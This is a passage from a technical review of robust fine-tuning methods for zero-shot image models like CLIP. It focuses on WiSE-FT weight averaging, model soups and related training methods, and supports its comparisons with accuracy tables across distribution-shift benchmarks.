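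Full fine-tuning also does better when the pretrained features are poor and need correcting. Kumar and colleagues repeated their animal experiment with an older pretrained network whose ImageNet accuracy was 10% worse. Both methods did worse than before, but full fine-tuning now did better under shift, by 71% to 66%. Wortsman and colleagues report that zero-shot CLIP gets less than 30% on the shifted tests for satellite images and wildlife photographs. With accuracy that low, CLIP has little to lose on those tests from training on the task.

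A more recent result seems to contradict all of this. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) compared seven ways of fine-tuning on DomainNet, a set of images in six styles, including photographs, paintings and rough drawings. They trained on one style and tested on the others. Full fine-tuning had the highest "OOD robustness", at 73%, and the linear probe had the lowest, at 61%. The five methods that train a small number of parameters inside the network did about as well as full fine-tuning.

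These numbers do not measure effective robustness. The paper does not formally define its score, but it appears to be the highest accuracy a model reached on the unseen styles at any point in training. A method can score well simply by being more accurate everywhere, and Li and colleagues observe that the score closely tracks ordinary accuracy, as accuracy on the line would predict. Their model was also a vision transformer pretrained on the labelled pictures of ImageNet-21k, not CLIP, so it had no zero-shot advantage to lose.

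On the same collection, Kumar and colleagues found the opposite, with 79.7% for the probe and 55.5% for full fine-tuning after training on about 20,000 sketches. The two studies differed in network, pretraining and amount of data, and nobody has varied these one at a time. Li and colleagues' result is good evidence that a probe can be too weak when the pretrained features suit the task poorly, but it is not evidence that fine-tuning preserves a zero-shot model's robustness.

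## Interpolating between zero-shot and fine-tuned weights

Fine-tuning CLIP produces a second set of weights that does better than the original on ImageNet but worse on most shifted tests. In 2021 Wortsman and colleagues averaged the two sets, weight by weight, in a method they call WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning). The averaged model beat both the zero-shot and the fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and on all five shifted tests.

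### The procedure

1. Build the zero-shot classifier from the class names and use it as the network's final layer. Call the full set of weights, encoder and final layer together, θ₀.
2. Fine-tune the network on labelled reference images in the usual way. Call the result θ₁.
3. Choose a mixing coefficient α between 0 and 1, and average every weight with its counterpart:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

Setting α to 0 gives the zero-shot model, and setting it to 1 gives the fine-tuned one. When α is 0.5, a weight that fine-tuning moved from 0.20 to 0.30 becomes 0.25. The averaged network has the same size and shape as the original, so it takes no longer to classify an image. Trying another α means repeating step 3 and testing again, with no further training.

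Averaging the weights is useful only if the pretrained model can already do the task before fine-tuning. CLIP can, because it builds a classifier from class names. A network pretrained on ImageNet and adapted to satellite images, for example, starts with a random final layer, so its θ₀ is useless as a classifier.

### Results for CLIP on ImageNet

The main experiment used CLIP's ViT-L/14@336px. The zero-shot column lists OpenAI's published scores. The fine-tuning comparison above uses zero-shot scores from the team's own run of the same model, which differ from OpenAI's by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points, depending on the test.

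| Test set | Zero-shot | End-to-end fine-tuning | Average of the two, α = 0.5 | Average of zero-shot and linear probe, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 86.2% | 86.8% | 83.7% |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.1% | 76.8% | 79.5% | 76.3% |
| ImageNet-R | 88.9% | 79.8% | 89.4% | 89.6% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.2% | 57.9% | 64.7% | 63.0% |
| ObjectNet | 70.0% | 63.3% | 71.1% | 70.7% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.2% | 65.4% | 79.9% | 79.7% |
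| Average of the five shifts | 73.3% | 68.6% | 76.9% | 75.9% |

Averaging the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights raised accuracy on the shifted tests by 8.3 pp over the fine-tuned model and by 3.6 pp over the zero-shot model. The averaged model's relative robustness (τ) compared with zero-shot CLIP ranges from +0.5 pp on ImageNet-R to +9.4 pp on ImageNetV2.

Effective robustness (ρ) gives a less flattering result. On the illustrative trend that served earlier to calculate ρ, logit(y) = 0.9 × logit(x) − 0.5, the three models compare as follows on ImageNetV2:

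| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Predicted by the trend | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.2% | 70.1% | 63.4% | +6.7 pp |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2% | 76.8% | 75.9% | +0.9 pp |
| Average, α = 0.5 | 86.8% | 79.5% | 76.8% | +2.7 pp |

The averaged model has the highest accuracy on ImageNetV2 but only about 40% of zero-shot CLIP's ρ. The baseline fitted by Andreassen and colleagues supports the same conclusion, with ρ values of +5.9 pp for the zero-shot model, −0.1 pp for the fine-tuned model and +1.8 pp for the averaged model. ρ shrinks partly because there is less room above the line at higher accuracy. On the logit scale, the zero-shot model lies 0.30 above the illustrative trend and the averaged model 0.16, so the averaged model keeps about half of the distance.

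The same calculation for other values of α shows that ρ and shifted accuracy favour different models. This table uses the team's own zero-shot run:

| α | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ρ on ImageNetV2 | Average of the five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6% | 70.5% | +6.7 pp | 73.3% |
| 0.25 | 84.2% | 77.5% | +4.3 pp | 77.1% |
| 0.5 | 86.8% | 79.5% | +2.7 pp | 76.9% |
| 0.75 | 87.0% | 78.8% | +1.8 pp | 74.1% |
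| 1 | 86.2% | 76.8% | +0.9 pp | 68.6% |

ρ falls steadily as the fine-tuned weights get a larger share. Anyone who chose a model by ρ alone would keep the zero-shot CLIP, which is 9 pp less accurate on ImageNetV2 and 10 pp less accurate on ImageNet than the average with α = 0.5.

#### Comparison with other ways of training

Wortsman and colleagues tested whether gentler fine-tuning could do as well as averaging on the smaller ViT-B/16. They varied the learning rate, the length of training and the stopping point, and also tried a penalty, λ‖θ − θ₀‖², that holds the weights close to the zero-shot ones. None of these settings beat the curve they got by fine-tuning once at a fairly high learning rate and then varying α. A practitioner can therefore fine-tune aggressively and tune only α, which takes much less compute than searching over training settings whose effect on shifted data the reference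 score doesn't reflect.

Only other forms of weight averaging reached the curve. Many developers keep an exponential moving average μ of the weights during training, updating it at each step t by μ ← βμ + (1 − β)θ_t, with β slightly below 1. If μ starts at θ₀, then after T steps it is a WiSE-FT average with α = 1 − β^T and a running average of the training weights in place of θ₁. Ten passes through ImageNet in batches of 512 take about 25,000 steps, so β = 0.99999 gives α ≈ 0.22.

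#### Other models and datasets

The team repeated the experiment on ALIGN and two BASIC models, which are Google's counterparts to CLIP, and on a ViT-H/14 trained on the class labels of Google's JFT dataset, without captions. To get a zero-shot classifier from the ViT-H/14, they matched 973 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes to JFT classes by hand.

| Model | ImageNet: zero-shot | ImageNet: fine-tuned | ImageNet: α = 0.5 | Five shifts: zero-shot | Five shifts: fine-tuned | Five shifts: α = 0.5 |
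|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% | 58.1% | 53.8% | 63.0% |
| ALIGN | 76.4% | 88.2% | 86.3% | 74.6% | 75.0% | 78.4% |
| ViT-H/14 (JFT) | 72.9% | 85.4% | 82.9% | 65.3% | 69.8% | 72.1% |
| BASIC-M | 81.4% | 86.2% | 85.6% | 74.5% | 73.2% | 77.3% |
| BASIC-L | 85.6% | 87.5% | 87.9% | 84.1% | 76.3% | 83.4% |

The average was more accurate on the shifted tests than both the zero-shot and fine-tuned models in every case except BASIC-L, where it was 0.7 pp worse than the zero-shot model. Fine-tuning barely improved BASIC-L's accuracy on ImageNet, so averaging in the fine-tuned weights could help little. With a smaller share of them, α = 0.2, the average reached 87.5% on ImageNet and 85.0% on the shifted tests. For ALIGN and the JFT model, the average at α = 0.5 was about 2 pp less accurate on ImageNet than the fine-tuned model, so it beat that model only on the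 shifted tests.

The gains also vary between types of shift. On YTBB-Robust, a set of video frames, a linear probe cut accuracy from 95.8% to 66.5%. Averaging the weights raised it to 89.7%, still 6 percentage points below zero-shot CLIP. On CIFAR-10.1, the averaged model reached 97.6%, higher than both the zero-shot model (92.5%) and the fine-tuned one (95.9%).

More surprisingly, averaging helped on data of the same kind as the fine-tuning set. Fine-tuning directly minimises error on the task's training examples, so one would expect it to do best on such data. But on seven datasets, from textures to car models, α = 0.5 beat ordinary fine-tuning by 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points on the reference test. On CIFAR-10 it halved the error rate, from 1.4% to 0.7%.

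### Two classifiers with different mistakes

The method is easiest to understand for a linear probe, because only the final layer W changes. The score of a picture x under the averaged weights is then

g(x)ᵀ[(1 − α)W₀ + αW₁] = (1 − α) · g(x)ᵀW₀ + α · g(x)ᵀW₁

The right-hand side is the average of the two classifiers' scores. Averaging the outputs of several classifiers is an old technique, which works when they make different mistakes. It works especially well when the classifier that is right about a picture also gives its answer a clear lead. Some invented scores show why:

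| Picture | Zero-shot scores | Fine-tuned scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketch of a lemon | lemon 8, orange 5 | lemon 5, orange 6 | lemon 6.5, orange 5.5 |
| Photograph of a lemon | lemon 5, orange 6 | lemon 9, orange 5 | lemon 7, orange 5.5 |

Each classifier gets one picture wrong by a small margin, and the average gets both right.

Wortsman and colleagues found this pattern in CLIP. Cases where exactly one model classified an image correctly were more common between the zero-shot model and the linear probe than between two probes trained on different halves of ImageNet. When the zero-shot model and the probe disagreed, the average of the two models gave the probe's answer more often on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, and the zero-shot model's answer more often on the other shifts. The gap between a model's highest and second-highest scores was likewise larger for the probe on ImageNet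 and larger for the zero-shot model under shift.

The benefit does not depend on the two models being related. Zero-shot CLIP and EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent) differ in architecture and training, but averaging their outputs still improved accuracy. With three quarters of the weight on EfficientNet-L2, average accuracy on the distribution shifts rose from 71.5% to 76.5%, and ImageNet accuracy rose from 88.3% to 88.6%. This method requires running both networks on every image, instead of the single network produced by averaging weights.

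The method does not guarantee that the better model will also be the more confident one. If the zero-shot model is confidently wrong, averaging carries its mistakes into the result.

### Why averaging all the weights works at all

End-to-end fine-tuning changes every layer, and a network multiplies the weights of one layer by those of the next. Averaging weights is then no longer the same as averaging outputs. Take the smallest possible case, a network with one weight in each of two layers and output v × b × x. If fine-tuning moves v by Δv and b by Δb, the average of the two outputs differs from the output of the averaged weights by

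α(1 − α) × Δv × Δb × x

Suppose a model's output is vbx, both weights start at 1, x = 1 and α = 0.5. If fine-tuning moves v to 1.2 and b to 1.1, averaging the outputs gives 1.160 and averaging the weights gives 1.155. If it moves v to 3 and b to 2, averaging the outputs gives 3.5 and averaging the weights gives 3. Moving the weights ten times as far makes the gap a hundred times larger, from 0.005 to 0.5. Averaging weights thus comes close to averaging outputs when fine-tuning moves the weights only a little.

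Wortsman and colleagues prove the general version. If the network's output changes linearly with its weights along the path from θ₀ to θ₁, so that f(θ) = f(θ₀) + ∇f(θ₀)ᵀ(θ − θ₀), then

f((1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁) = f(θ₀) + α∇f(θ₀)ᵀ(θ₁ − θ₀) = (1 − α)f(θ₀) + αf(θ₁)

Real fine-tuning satisfies this condition only roughly. The two kinds of averaging gave different accuracies in the experiments, though both improved on the fine-tuned model.

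#### Linear mode connectivity

Averaging the weights of two networks trained separately from random starting weights usually produces a network that does no better than guessing. One reason is that the order of the units inside a layer is arbitrary. If one network's first unit responds to stripes and its second to wheels, another network may have them the other way round. Averaging then produces two units that each respond weakly to both.

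Two sets of weights are linearly mode connected if the network performs about as well everywhere on the straight line between them as it does at the ends. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), a study of image generators and contrastive models, researchers commonly see this when two networks share an early part of their training or when the units of one have been reordered to match the other.

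CLIP before and after fine-tuning is an extreme example of shared training, because the two models share all of their pretraining. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) also gives shared pretraining as a reason to expect models fine-tuned from one large pretrained model to be linearly connected, and adds that very large networks may be more likely to be connected. It also notes that neither shared pretraining nor size guarantees that a given pair will average well.

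Width alone may matter. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) finds that separately trained networks become linearly connected without any reordering if they are wide enough and the final scores are rescaled. The averaged network's output then matches that of an ensemble of the originals, as in the linear account of WiSE-FT.

#### What is observed and what is unexplained

Wortsman and colleagues found that, on ImageNet and the five shifts, the averaged weights were at least as accurate at every α as choosing between the two models at random, using the fine-tuned model on a fraction α of the images and the zero-shot model on the rest. At α = 0.5, this random mixture would get 81.4% on ImageNet and 71.0% on the shifts, while the averaged weights got 86.8% and 76.9%. On each test, the averaged weights also beat both the zero-shot and fine-tuned models at some α.

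Neither regularity has been proven for real networks. Wortsman and colleagues point to a conjecture from earlier work that fine-tuned solutions lie around the edge of a low-error basin and that averaging them moves towards its centre. This could explain the gain on reference data, but not why the same straight line between the weights should also work well for sketches when the fine-tuning used ImageNet's photographs. They leave the link between the two kinds of error as an open problem.

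A path between two sets of weights that has low error on reference data may not have low error on other data. *SAM-on-the-Curve* (2026) argues that small changes to the weights along such a path can raise the error. Its method looks for curved paths where nearby weights also have low error, and it gained up to 6.09 percentage points over the standard method on severely blurred CIFAR-10 images. The networks were trained separately and the shift was synthetic, so the result is only indirect evidence about CLIP.

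### Choosing α without shifted data

Labelled images from the shifted distribution can be used to choose α, but they usually aren't available in advance. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 in that case. They compared this default with the α that scored best on the test data for two CLIP models, using both end-to-end fine-tuning and a linear probe for each. The best α improved the average of reference and shifted accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. On individual test sets the default lost more, up to 2.4 points on ImageNet-A.

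Choosing α by reference accuracy alone tends to give the fine-tuned weights too large a share. Their published scores for every α make it possible to see how much this costs, and to try a simple alternative, which is to take the smallest α whose ImageNet accuracy is within 0.5 pp of the best:

| Model | α with the best ImageNet accuracy | Shifted accuracy there | Shifted accuracy at α = 0.5 | Shifted accuracy with the 0.5 pp rule | Best possible |
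|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14@336px | 0.60 to 0.70 | 74.9% to 76.0% | 76.9% | 77.2% (α = 0.45) | 77.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.65 to 0.75 | 59.8% to 61.4% | 63.0% | 62.6% (α = 0.55) | 63.5% |
| ALIGN | 0.90 to 0.95 | 75.6% to 76.2% | 78.4% | 77.5% (α = 0.75) | 78.4% |

Even the α with the highest reference accuracy beats ordinary fine-tuning under shift in all three cases. The 0.5 pp rule comes within 1 pp of the best possible shifted accuracy, because ImageNet accuracy is almost flat near its peak while shifted accuracy is already falling. Three models on one family of tests are a small sample, so the rule is only a reasonable heuristic.

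The best value of α also depends on the amount of training data. With one labelled image per class, zero-shot CLIP was more accurate than a linear probe on average over seven datasets, and small values of α worked best. With more images, the probe overtook it and larger values worked better. Each model's share should therefore roughly reflect how good it is at the task.

Some later papers choose α using the test data. *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2* (2026), which presents a search model for clothing images, tried ten values and kept the one with the largest worst-case lead over two baselines on the evaluation benchmarks. The paper argues that tuning a single number leaves little room for overfitting. That is true, but the reported score is still the best of ten attempts, and this choice alone can produce differences of 1 or 2 pp between WiSE-FT and a rival method.

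Other researchers fit the coefficients or avoid them. *AlphaWiSE* (2026) gives each of 499 blocks of weights its own α, starts each at 0.5, and adjusts it on a small set of examples. It averages a model that adapted freely to new data with one trained to keep more of what it had already learned. In video retrieval, *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (2026) adds a penalty during training to preserve the model's general ability. One training run with the penalty reached the same point as training without it and averaging the weights afterwards. This removes α but adds the strength of the penalty as a setting.

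### Wildlife photographs, where two studies disagree

Averaging should be least useful where the zero-shot model is bad at the task, as it is on the camera-trap photographs of WILDS-iWildCam. The evidence on this dataset conflicts. Wortsman and colleagues found a clear gain in macro F1 with an α of 0.5. In *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling*, Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) found a clear loss with the same α.

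| | Wortsman and colleagues | Aminbeidokhti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP model | ViT-L/14@336px | ViT-B/16 |
| Captions for the classes | Written by hand for this dataset | "a photo of a {class}" |
| Zero-shot, reference / new cameras | 15.1 / 15.5 | 11.5 / 12.7 |
| Fine-tuned, reference / new cameras | 52.1 / 39.9 | 46.5 / 36.4 |
| Average, reference / new cameras | 55.8 / 46.1 | 38.6 / 31.1 |

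Aminbeidokhti and colleagues attribute this to zero-shot CLIP's weakness on these pictures. On DomainNet, where CLIP is strong, the same averaging raised the accuracy of a model fine-tuned on sketches from 62.4% to 75.2% on the other styles, above the zero-shot model's 72.8%.

A weak zero-shot model cannot be the whole reason, because the larger CLIP was nearly as weak on wildlife and still improved the average by 6 points on new cameras. The larger model's features may suit the task better than its zero-shot score suggests, and better captions and a wider network can both make averaging more reliable. The training also differed. By default, Wortsman and colleagues train for ten passes through the data at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, while the 2025 study trained for 20 passes and picked the learning rate by validation score from values between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻². Training for longer or at a higher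 learning rate moves the weights further, which makes averaging less reliable, as the two-weight example shows. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

The coin-flip mixture helps to distinguish a problem with the interpolation path from a poor model at one end of it. In the 2025 study, the mixture would score 29.0 on the reference test and 24.6 on new cameras, while the averaged weights scored 38.6 and 31.1. The path itself was therefore sound, and the result was poor because half of the weight went to a model that could hardly do the task. A larger α might have done better, but the study reports only 0.5.

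Interpolation does seem to fail for LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by adding a small, low-rank update to each weight matrix. Averaging its weights with the zero-shot weights lowered its reference score from 49.7 to 22.4, below the 30.6 of a mixture that picks between the two models at random. Averaging also lowered accuracy on both wildlife tests for the other six training methods in the comparison.

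In both studies, averaging the weights moved the reference score in the same direction as performance on new cameras. Both rose in one study and fell in the other, where the reference score dropped by 8 points. Comparing the averaged model with the fine-tuned model on ordinary validation data would therefore have revealed the failure without any shifted images.

### Bird species missing from the fine-tuning data

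In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026) tested weight averaging on classes that were not in the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned a large CLIP-type model, a ViT-H/14 pretrained on filtered web data, on photographs of 200 bird species paired with their names. They then tested it on 348 other bird categories from a different dataset. The model classified each picture by matching it to captions of the form "a photo of a {class name}".

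| α | The 200 species in the training data | The 348 held-out categories |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained) | 88.8% | 82.9% |
| 0.25 | 90.9% | 83.6% |
| 0.5 | 91.5% | 82.3% |
| 0.75 | 91.4% | 78.1% |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 91.1% | 71.6% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the training species by 2.3 pp but lowered it on the held-out birds from 82.9% to 71.6%. Averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned weights with α = 0.5 kept the whole gain on the training species and brought accuracy on the held-out birds back to 82.3%, just below the pretrained model. Only α = 0.25 did better than the pretrained model on the held-out birds, by 0.7 pp.

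In a harder test, the captions described a bird's features without naming it. The averaged model did beat both endpoints, at least when trained on names and descriptions together. It chose the right description for 17.0% of held-out pictures, compared with 13.9% for the pretrained model and 15.1% for the fine-tuned one.

Onda and colleagues use averaging to check whether the damage from fine-tuning is reversible. They tested one network, with one training run per method and five values of α. Their experiment does not measure ρ, which compares two test sets with the same classes. Andreassen and colleagues had found that a network can keep its old abilities during fine-tuning and still lose its effective robustness on the current task. The bird result is therefore evidence that averaging undoes forgetting, but it does not add to the ImageNet evidence that averaging restores part of ρ.

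## Other averaging schemes and training methods that limit the loss

WiSE-FT needs only one fine-tuning run and one number, α, so a more complex method has to outperform it to justify the extra work. *Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models* (Kim, Jeong et al., 2024) reports baseline accuracies for CLIP ViT-B/16. Fine-tuning raises accuracy on ImageNet from 68.3% to 80.7% but lowers it on ImageNet-R from 77.6% to 64.0%. WiSE-FT with α = 0.5 reaches 81.7% on ImageNet and 78.7% on ImageNet-R. Some alternatives work on models that have already been fine-tuned, and others change the training.

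### Combining or editing finished models

#### Model soups

WiSE-FT averages a fine-tuned model with the zero-shot one. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, averaged several fine-tuned models with each other. Developers usually discard all but the best of their fine-tuned models. A "greedy soup" uses some of the rest:

1. Fine-tune the same pretrained model many times, varying the learning rate, data augmentation, length of training and so on.
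2. Rank the models by accuracy on held-out pictures, here about 2% of ImageNet's training set.
3. Start with the best model and average in the next one. Keep it only if accuracy on the held-out pictures does not fall.
4. Repeat step 3 down the list.

A "uniform soup" averages all the models. Either way, the result is a single network that runs as fast as any of the models in it. The extra compute goes into training, although a developer searching for good settings has to do much of that anyway. For CLIP ViT-B/32, the team trained 72 models, and the greedy soup kept five.

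| CLIP ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | Average of five shifted tests |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 63.4% | 48.7% |
| Best single fine-tuned model | 80.4% | 47.8% |
| Second-best fine-tuned model | 79.9% | 43.9% |
| Uniform soup | 80.0% | 51.5% |
| Greedy soup | 81.0% | 50.8% |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 76.6% | 52.4% |

The two best single models differ by 0.5 pp on ImageNet but by 4 pp under distribution shift, and averaging removes much of the risk of picking the wrong one. The soups are also 3 to 4 pp more accurate than WiSE-FT on ImageNet and only 1 or 2 pp less accurate under shift.

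However, they do not restore effective robustness (ρ) on ImageNetV2. The uniform soup gets 68.6% there, and the baseline that Andreassen and colleagues fitted predicts 68.8% for an ordinary model with the same ImageNet accuracy. WiSE-FT has a ρ of +1.9 pp and the zero-shot model +5.5 pp.

Soups work for roughly the same reason as WiSE-FT. Wortsman and colleagues derived an approximation for how much worse the loss of a two-model soup is than that of an ensemble, which runs both models and averages their scores:

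soup loss − ensemble loss ≈ (α(1 − α)/2) × (−L″ + β²V)

L″ is the curvature of the soup's loss along the line between the two models. V measures how much the models' scores differ over the classes to which the soup gives high probability, and β scales the scores. A bowl-shaped loss (positive L″) favours the soup, and disagreement between the models favours the ensemble. The approximation tracked the real differences well except at the highest learning rate, where the models had moved far from their starting point. The greedy procedure usually rejects such models.

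#### Editing a single model: MonoSoup and LiNeS

Most people who download a fine-tuned model get one set of weights, not 72. Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026), in *Model soups need only one ingredient*, propose MonoSoup, which edits that one set and needs no pictures. For each layer:

1. Subtract the pretrained weights from the fine-tuned ones to get the update, W.
2. Split W by singular value decomposition into a sum of simple patterns with strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …
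3. Count the first k patterns as strong and the rest as weak. Here k is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), rounded to a whole number, and pᵢ is the share of σᵢ in the sum of all strengths.
4. Compute r = (σₖ₊₁/σ₁)², and c, the size of the weak part of W divided by the size of W.
5. Set λ_weak = r + (1 − r)c and λ_strong = 1 − λ_weak.
6. Add λ_strong × (strong part) + λ_weak × (weak part) to the pretrained weights.

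If σ₁ = 4, σₖ₊₁ = 1 and c = 0.4, then r = 0.0625, λ_weak = 0.44 and λ_strong = 0.56. Both parts shrink by about half. If both factors were exactly 0.5, the layer would be the WiSE-FT average with α = 0.5, so MonoSoup can be seen as a version of WiSE-FT that computes its coefficients separately for each layer.

On a set of 20 small classification tasks, a few strong patterns per layer were enough, but on ImageNet, dropping the weak patterns lowered accuracy on both reference and shifted data, even when the strong ones accounted for 95% of the update's squared size.

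The team applied MonoSoup to 70 of the ViT-B/32 models from the soup experiment. Poor models gained the most. The one with the lowest shifted accuracy rose from 36.7% to 42.8% under shift and from 76.5% to 78.0% on ImageNet. The claim that MonoSoup beats a greedy soup depends on starting from the model with the best shifted accuracy, which can't be identified without shifted test data. MonoSoup raised that model's shifted accuracy from 50.7% to 50.9%, or to 51.6% with a hand-set threshold in step 3. Starting from the model with the best ImageNet accuracy, MonoSoup reached 80.3% on ImageNet and 48.9% under shift, below the greedy soup on both.

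LiNeS (Wang et al., 2025) is a coarser way of editing one model. It multiplies each transformer block's whole update by a factor that grows linearly with depth, so the early layers stay closer to their pretrained values. Setting the factors requires labelled data. In Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues' plots, averaged over the 70 models, applying WiSE-FT after MonoSoup gave a better trade-off between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under distribution shift than either LiNeS or WiSE-FT alone.

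#### A different mix for each picture

All these methods use the same weights for every image, which can lower accuracy. In *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction*, Zhu, Cui and Zhang (2024) mixed zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 and found that the best α was 0.5 for ImageNet and 0.3 for the shifted tests. Using 0.3 lowered ImageNet accuracy by 3.6 pp, and using 0.5 lowered accuracy on the shifted tests by 1.6 pp.

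Their method, VRF, sets the mix for each picture by how much it resembles those on which fine-tuning helped:

1. Run both models on the training set. Store the fine-tuned encoder's features for every picture that the fine-tuned model gets right and the zero-shot model gets wrong.
2. For a new picture, find the distance d from its features to the k-th nearest stored picture, where k is 0.1% of the number stored.
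3. Give the fine-tuned model the weight ω = 1/(1 + e^((d − a)/b)), with a and b tuned on reference data.
4. Average the two models' probabilities with weights ω and 1 − ω.

With the example values a = 1.5 and b = 0.6, the fine-tuned model gets 86% of the weight for a picture at distance 0.4 and 45% for one at 1.63. These distances are about the smallest and largest in the tests. The nearest pictures were mostly of closely related species, such as newts, and the farthest were tattoos, cartoons and sketches.

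The rule is based on the weight that minimizes the mixture's variance. If the two models' errors are independent, with variances V₀ for the zero-shot model and V₁ for the fine-tuned one, the best weight for the fine-tuned model is ω = V₀/(V₀ + V₁). For example, a fine-tuned model with a third of the zero-shot model's variance should get three quarters of the weight. These variances are unknown for a new image, so the rule uses the distance as a proxy.

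VRF reached 82.3% on ImageNet and 61.8% on the five shifted tests, compared with 82.5% and 60.6% for WiSE-FT. But Zhu and colleagues chose WiSE-FT's α by reference accuracy, which tends to favour the fine-tuned weights too much. The original WiSE-FT experiments, with the default α of 0.5 and a fine-tuned model that scored almost the same as theirs, reached 81.7% and 63.0%. That is 0.6 pp worse than VRF on ImageNet but 1.2 pp better under shift, and WiSE-FT runs only one network per image instead of two.

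### Changing the training

#### Staying close to the zero-shot model

In the WiSE-FT experiments, penalising the model for moving away from its starting weights did not match weight averaging. In *Lipsum-FT*, Nam, Heo and Lee (2024) also found little benefit from this penalty, which raised CLIP ViT-B/16's average accuracy on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A only from 57.1% to 57.3%. Penalising changes in the model's class predictions instead raised it to 59.6%. Distance between weights is a crude constraint because a small change in some weights can alter the outputs far more than a large change in others.

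Their own method, Lipsum-FT, controls how the picture features match text. During fine-tuning, each step adds the following to the usual training on class labels:

1. Draw M strings of random tokens from the text encoder's vocabulary. They are nonsense, like the "lorem ipsum" filler text that gives the method its name.
2. Encode them with CLIP's text encoder, which stays fixed.
3. Compute the inner product of each picture's features with each string, once with the image encoder in training and once with a fixed copy of the original.
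4. Add the sum of the squared differences, divided by 2M, to the loss.

Training takes more compute because it also runs the fixed image encoder, but the finished model is no slower. It scored 83.3% on ImageNet and averaged 62.7% on the four shifted tests, with most of the gain on ImageNet-A (from 39.2% to 49.9%) and ImageNet-R (from 68.5% to 75.9%).

Nam and colleagues examined text because feature distortion did not explain their results. When CLIP was fine-tuned on DomainNet, the features of shifted images moved more than those of reference images, the opposite of what Kumar and colleagues' theory predicts. Instead, the ratio of shifted to reference accuracy was lower when fine-tuning changed how well image features matched random text by a larger amount.

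#### Fine-tuning with captions: FLYP and StarFT

Ordinary fine-tuning uses CLIP's text encoder only to set up the final layer. FLYP ("finetune like you pretrain"; Goyal et al., 2023) turns each label into a caption such as "a photo of a husky" and trains both encoders with CLIP's original image-caption matching loss. This raises the number of trained weights from 87 million to 150 million. One drawback is that if a batch contains two huskies, each one's caption counts as a wrong answer for the other.

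StarFT, the method of Kim and colleagues (a different team from R-Adapter's), adds a penalty to FLYP meant to stop the model from learning shortcuts. They asked a language model for misleading cues in photographs and turned these into phrases such as "in the snow" or "on the beach". They attach a random phrase to each caption and penalise the model if its matches between pictures and altered captions move away from the zero-shot model's. They leave out pairs in which the caption names the right class, since a weak zero-shot model would otherwise pass on its mistakes. They reduce the penalty linearly during training.

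Their breakdown of the gain shows that the misleading phrases contribute only a small part of it:

| CLIP ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | Average of four shifted tests |
|---|---|---|
| FLYP | 82.6% | 60.6% |
| With the penalty, on plain captions | 80.4% | 63.2% |
| With the penalty, on captions with random words | 82.3% | 63.8% |
| With the penalty, on captions with misleading phrases | 82.7% | 64.2% |
| Full StarFT | 82.9% | 64.4% |

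Matching the zero-shot model on plain captions gives 2.6 of the 3.8 pp gain but lowers ImageNet accuracy. Random words recover most of that loss. This agrees with Lipsum-FT, where nonsense text was enough. The phrases may matter more where backgrounds are misleading. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 40.2% with StarFT and 21.5% with FLYP, but the StarFT experiments did not test random words there.

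#### Training few weights: R-Adapter and GMixout

R-Adapter leaves all of CLIP's weights fixed and inserts a small trainable matrix A after each attention and feed-forward block in both encoders. A block's output X becomes X + XA. The method has four steps:

1. Train only the inserted matrices, with a matching loss that allows several correct captions per picture and so avoids FLYP's problem with repeated classes.
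2. At each step, switch off each matrix with probability 0.2.
3. Keep a running average of the matrices during training.
4. Afterwards, multiply the averaged matrices by α = 0.5 and merge them into the pretrained layers.

If W is the pretrained layer just before an inserted matrix, the fully adapted layer is W(A + I), where I is the identity matrix. Step 4 is then WiSE-FT in another form:

αW(A + I) + (1 − α)W = W(αA + I)

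For ViT-B/16, the method trains 20.5 million weights instead of 87 million. The merged model is as fast as the original and doesn't require storing a second full copy. Most of the gain over using the inserted matrices alone comes from the interpolation. On ViT-B/32, Kim and colleagues found that the inserted matrices alone gave 47.7% accuracy under shift, adding step 4 gave 53.5%, and the complete method gave 54.3%.

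GMixout, from Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, also trains few weights at a time, but it keeps changing which ones. It trains a random 10% of the weights for a fixed number of steps, such as 100, while the others stay at a reference value. It then moves the reference halfway towards the newly trained weights, draws another random 10%, and repeats. The final weights are in effect an average over many partly trained networks from a single run. For ViT-B/16 at a batch size of 16, this takes 2.6 GB of memory instead of 3.2 GB, but each step takes 123 milliseconds instead of 70. The memory saving matters more for large models. The team fine-tuned ViT-L/14@336px on one 24 GB graphics card, where full fine-tuning did not fit.

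On ImageNet, repeatedly redrawing the random set of weights to train hardly helped. GMixout, which does this, averaged 60.7% on the four shifted tests, compared with 60.5% for training one fixed random 10% of the weights.

### The methods side by side

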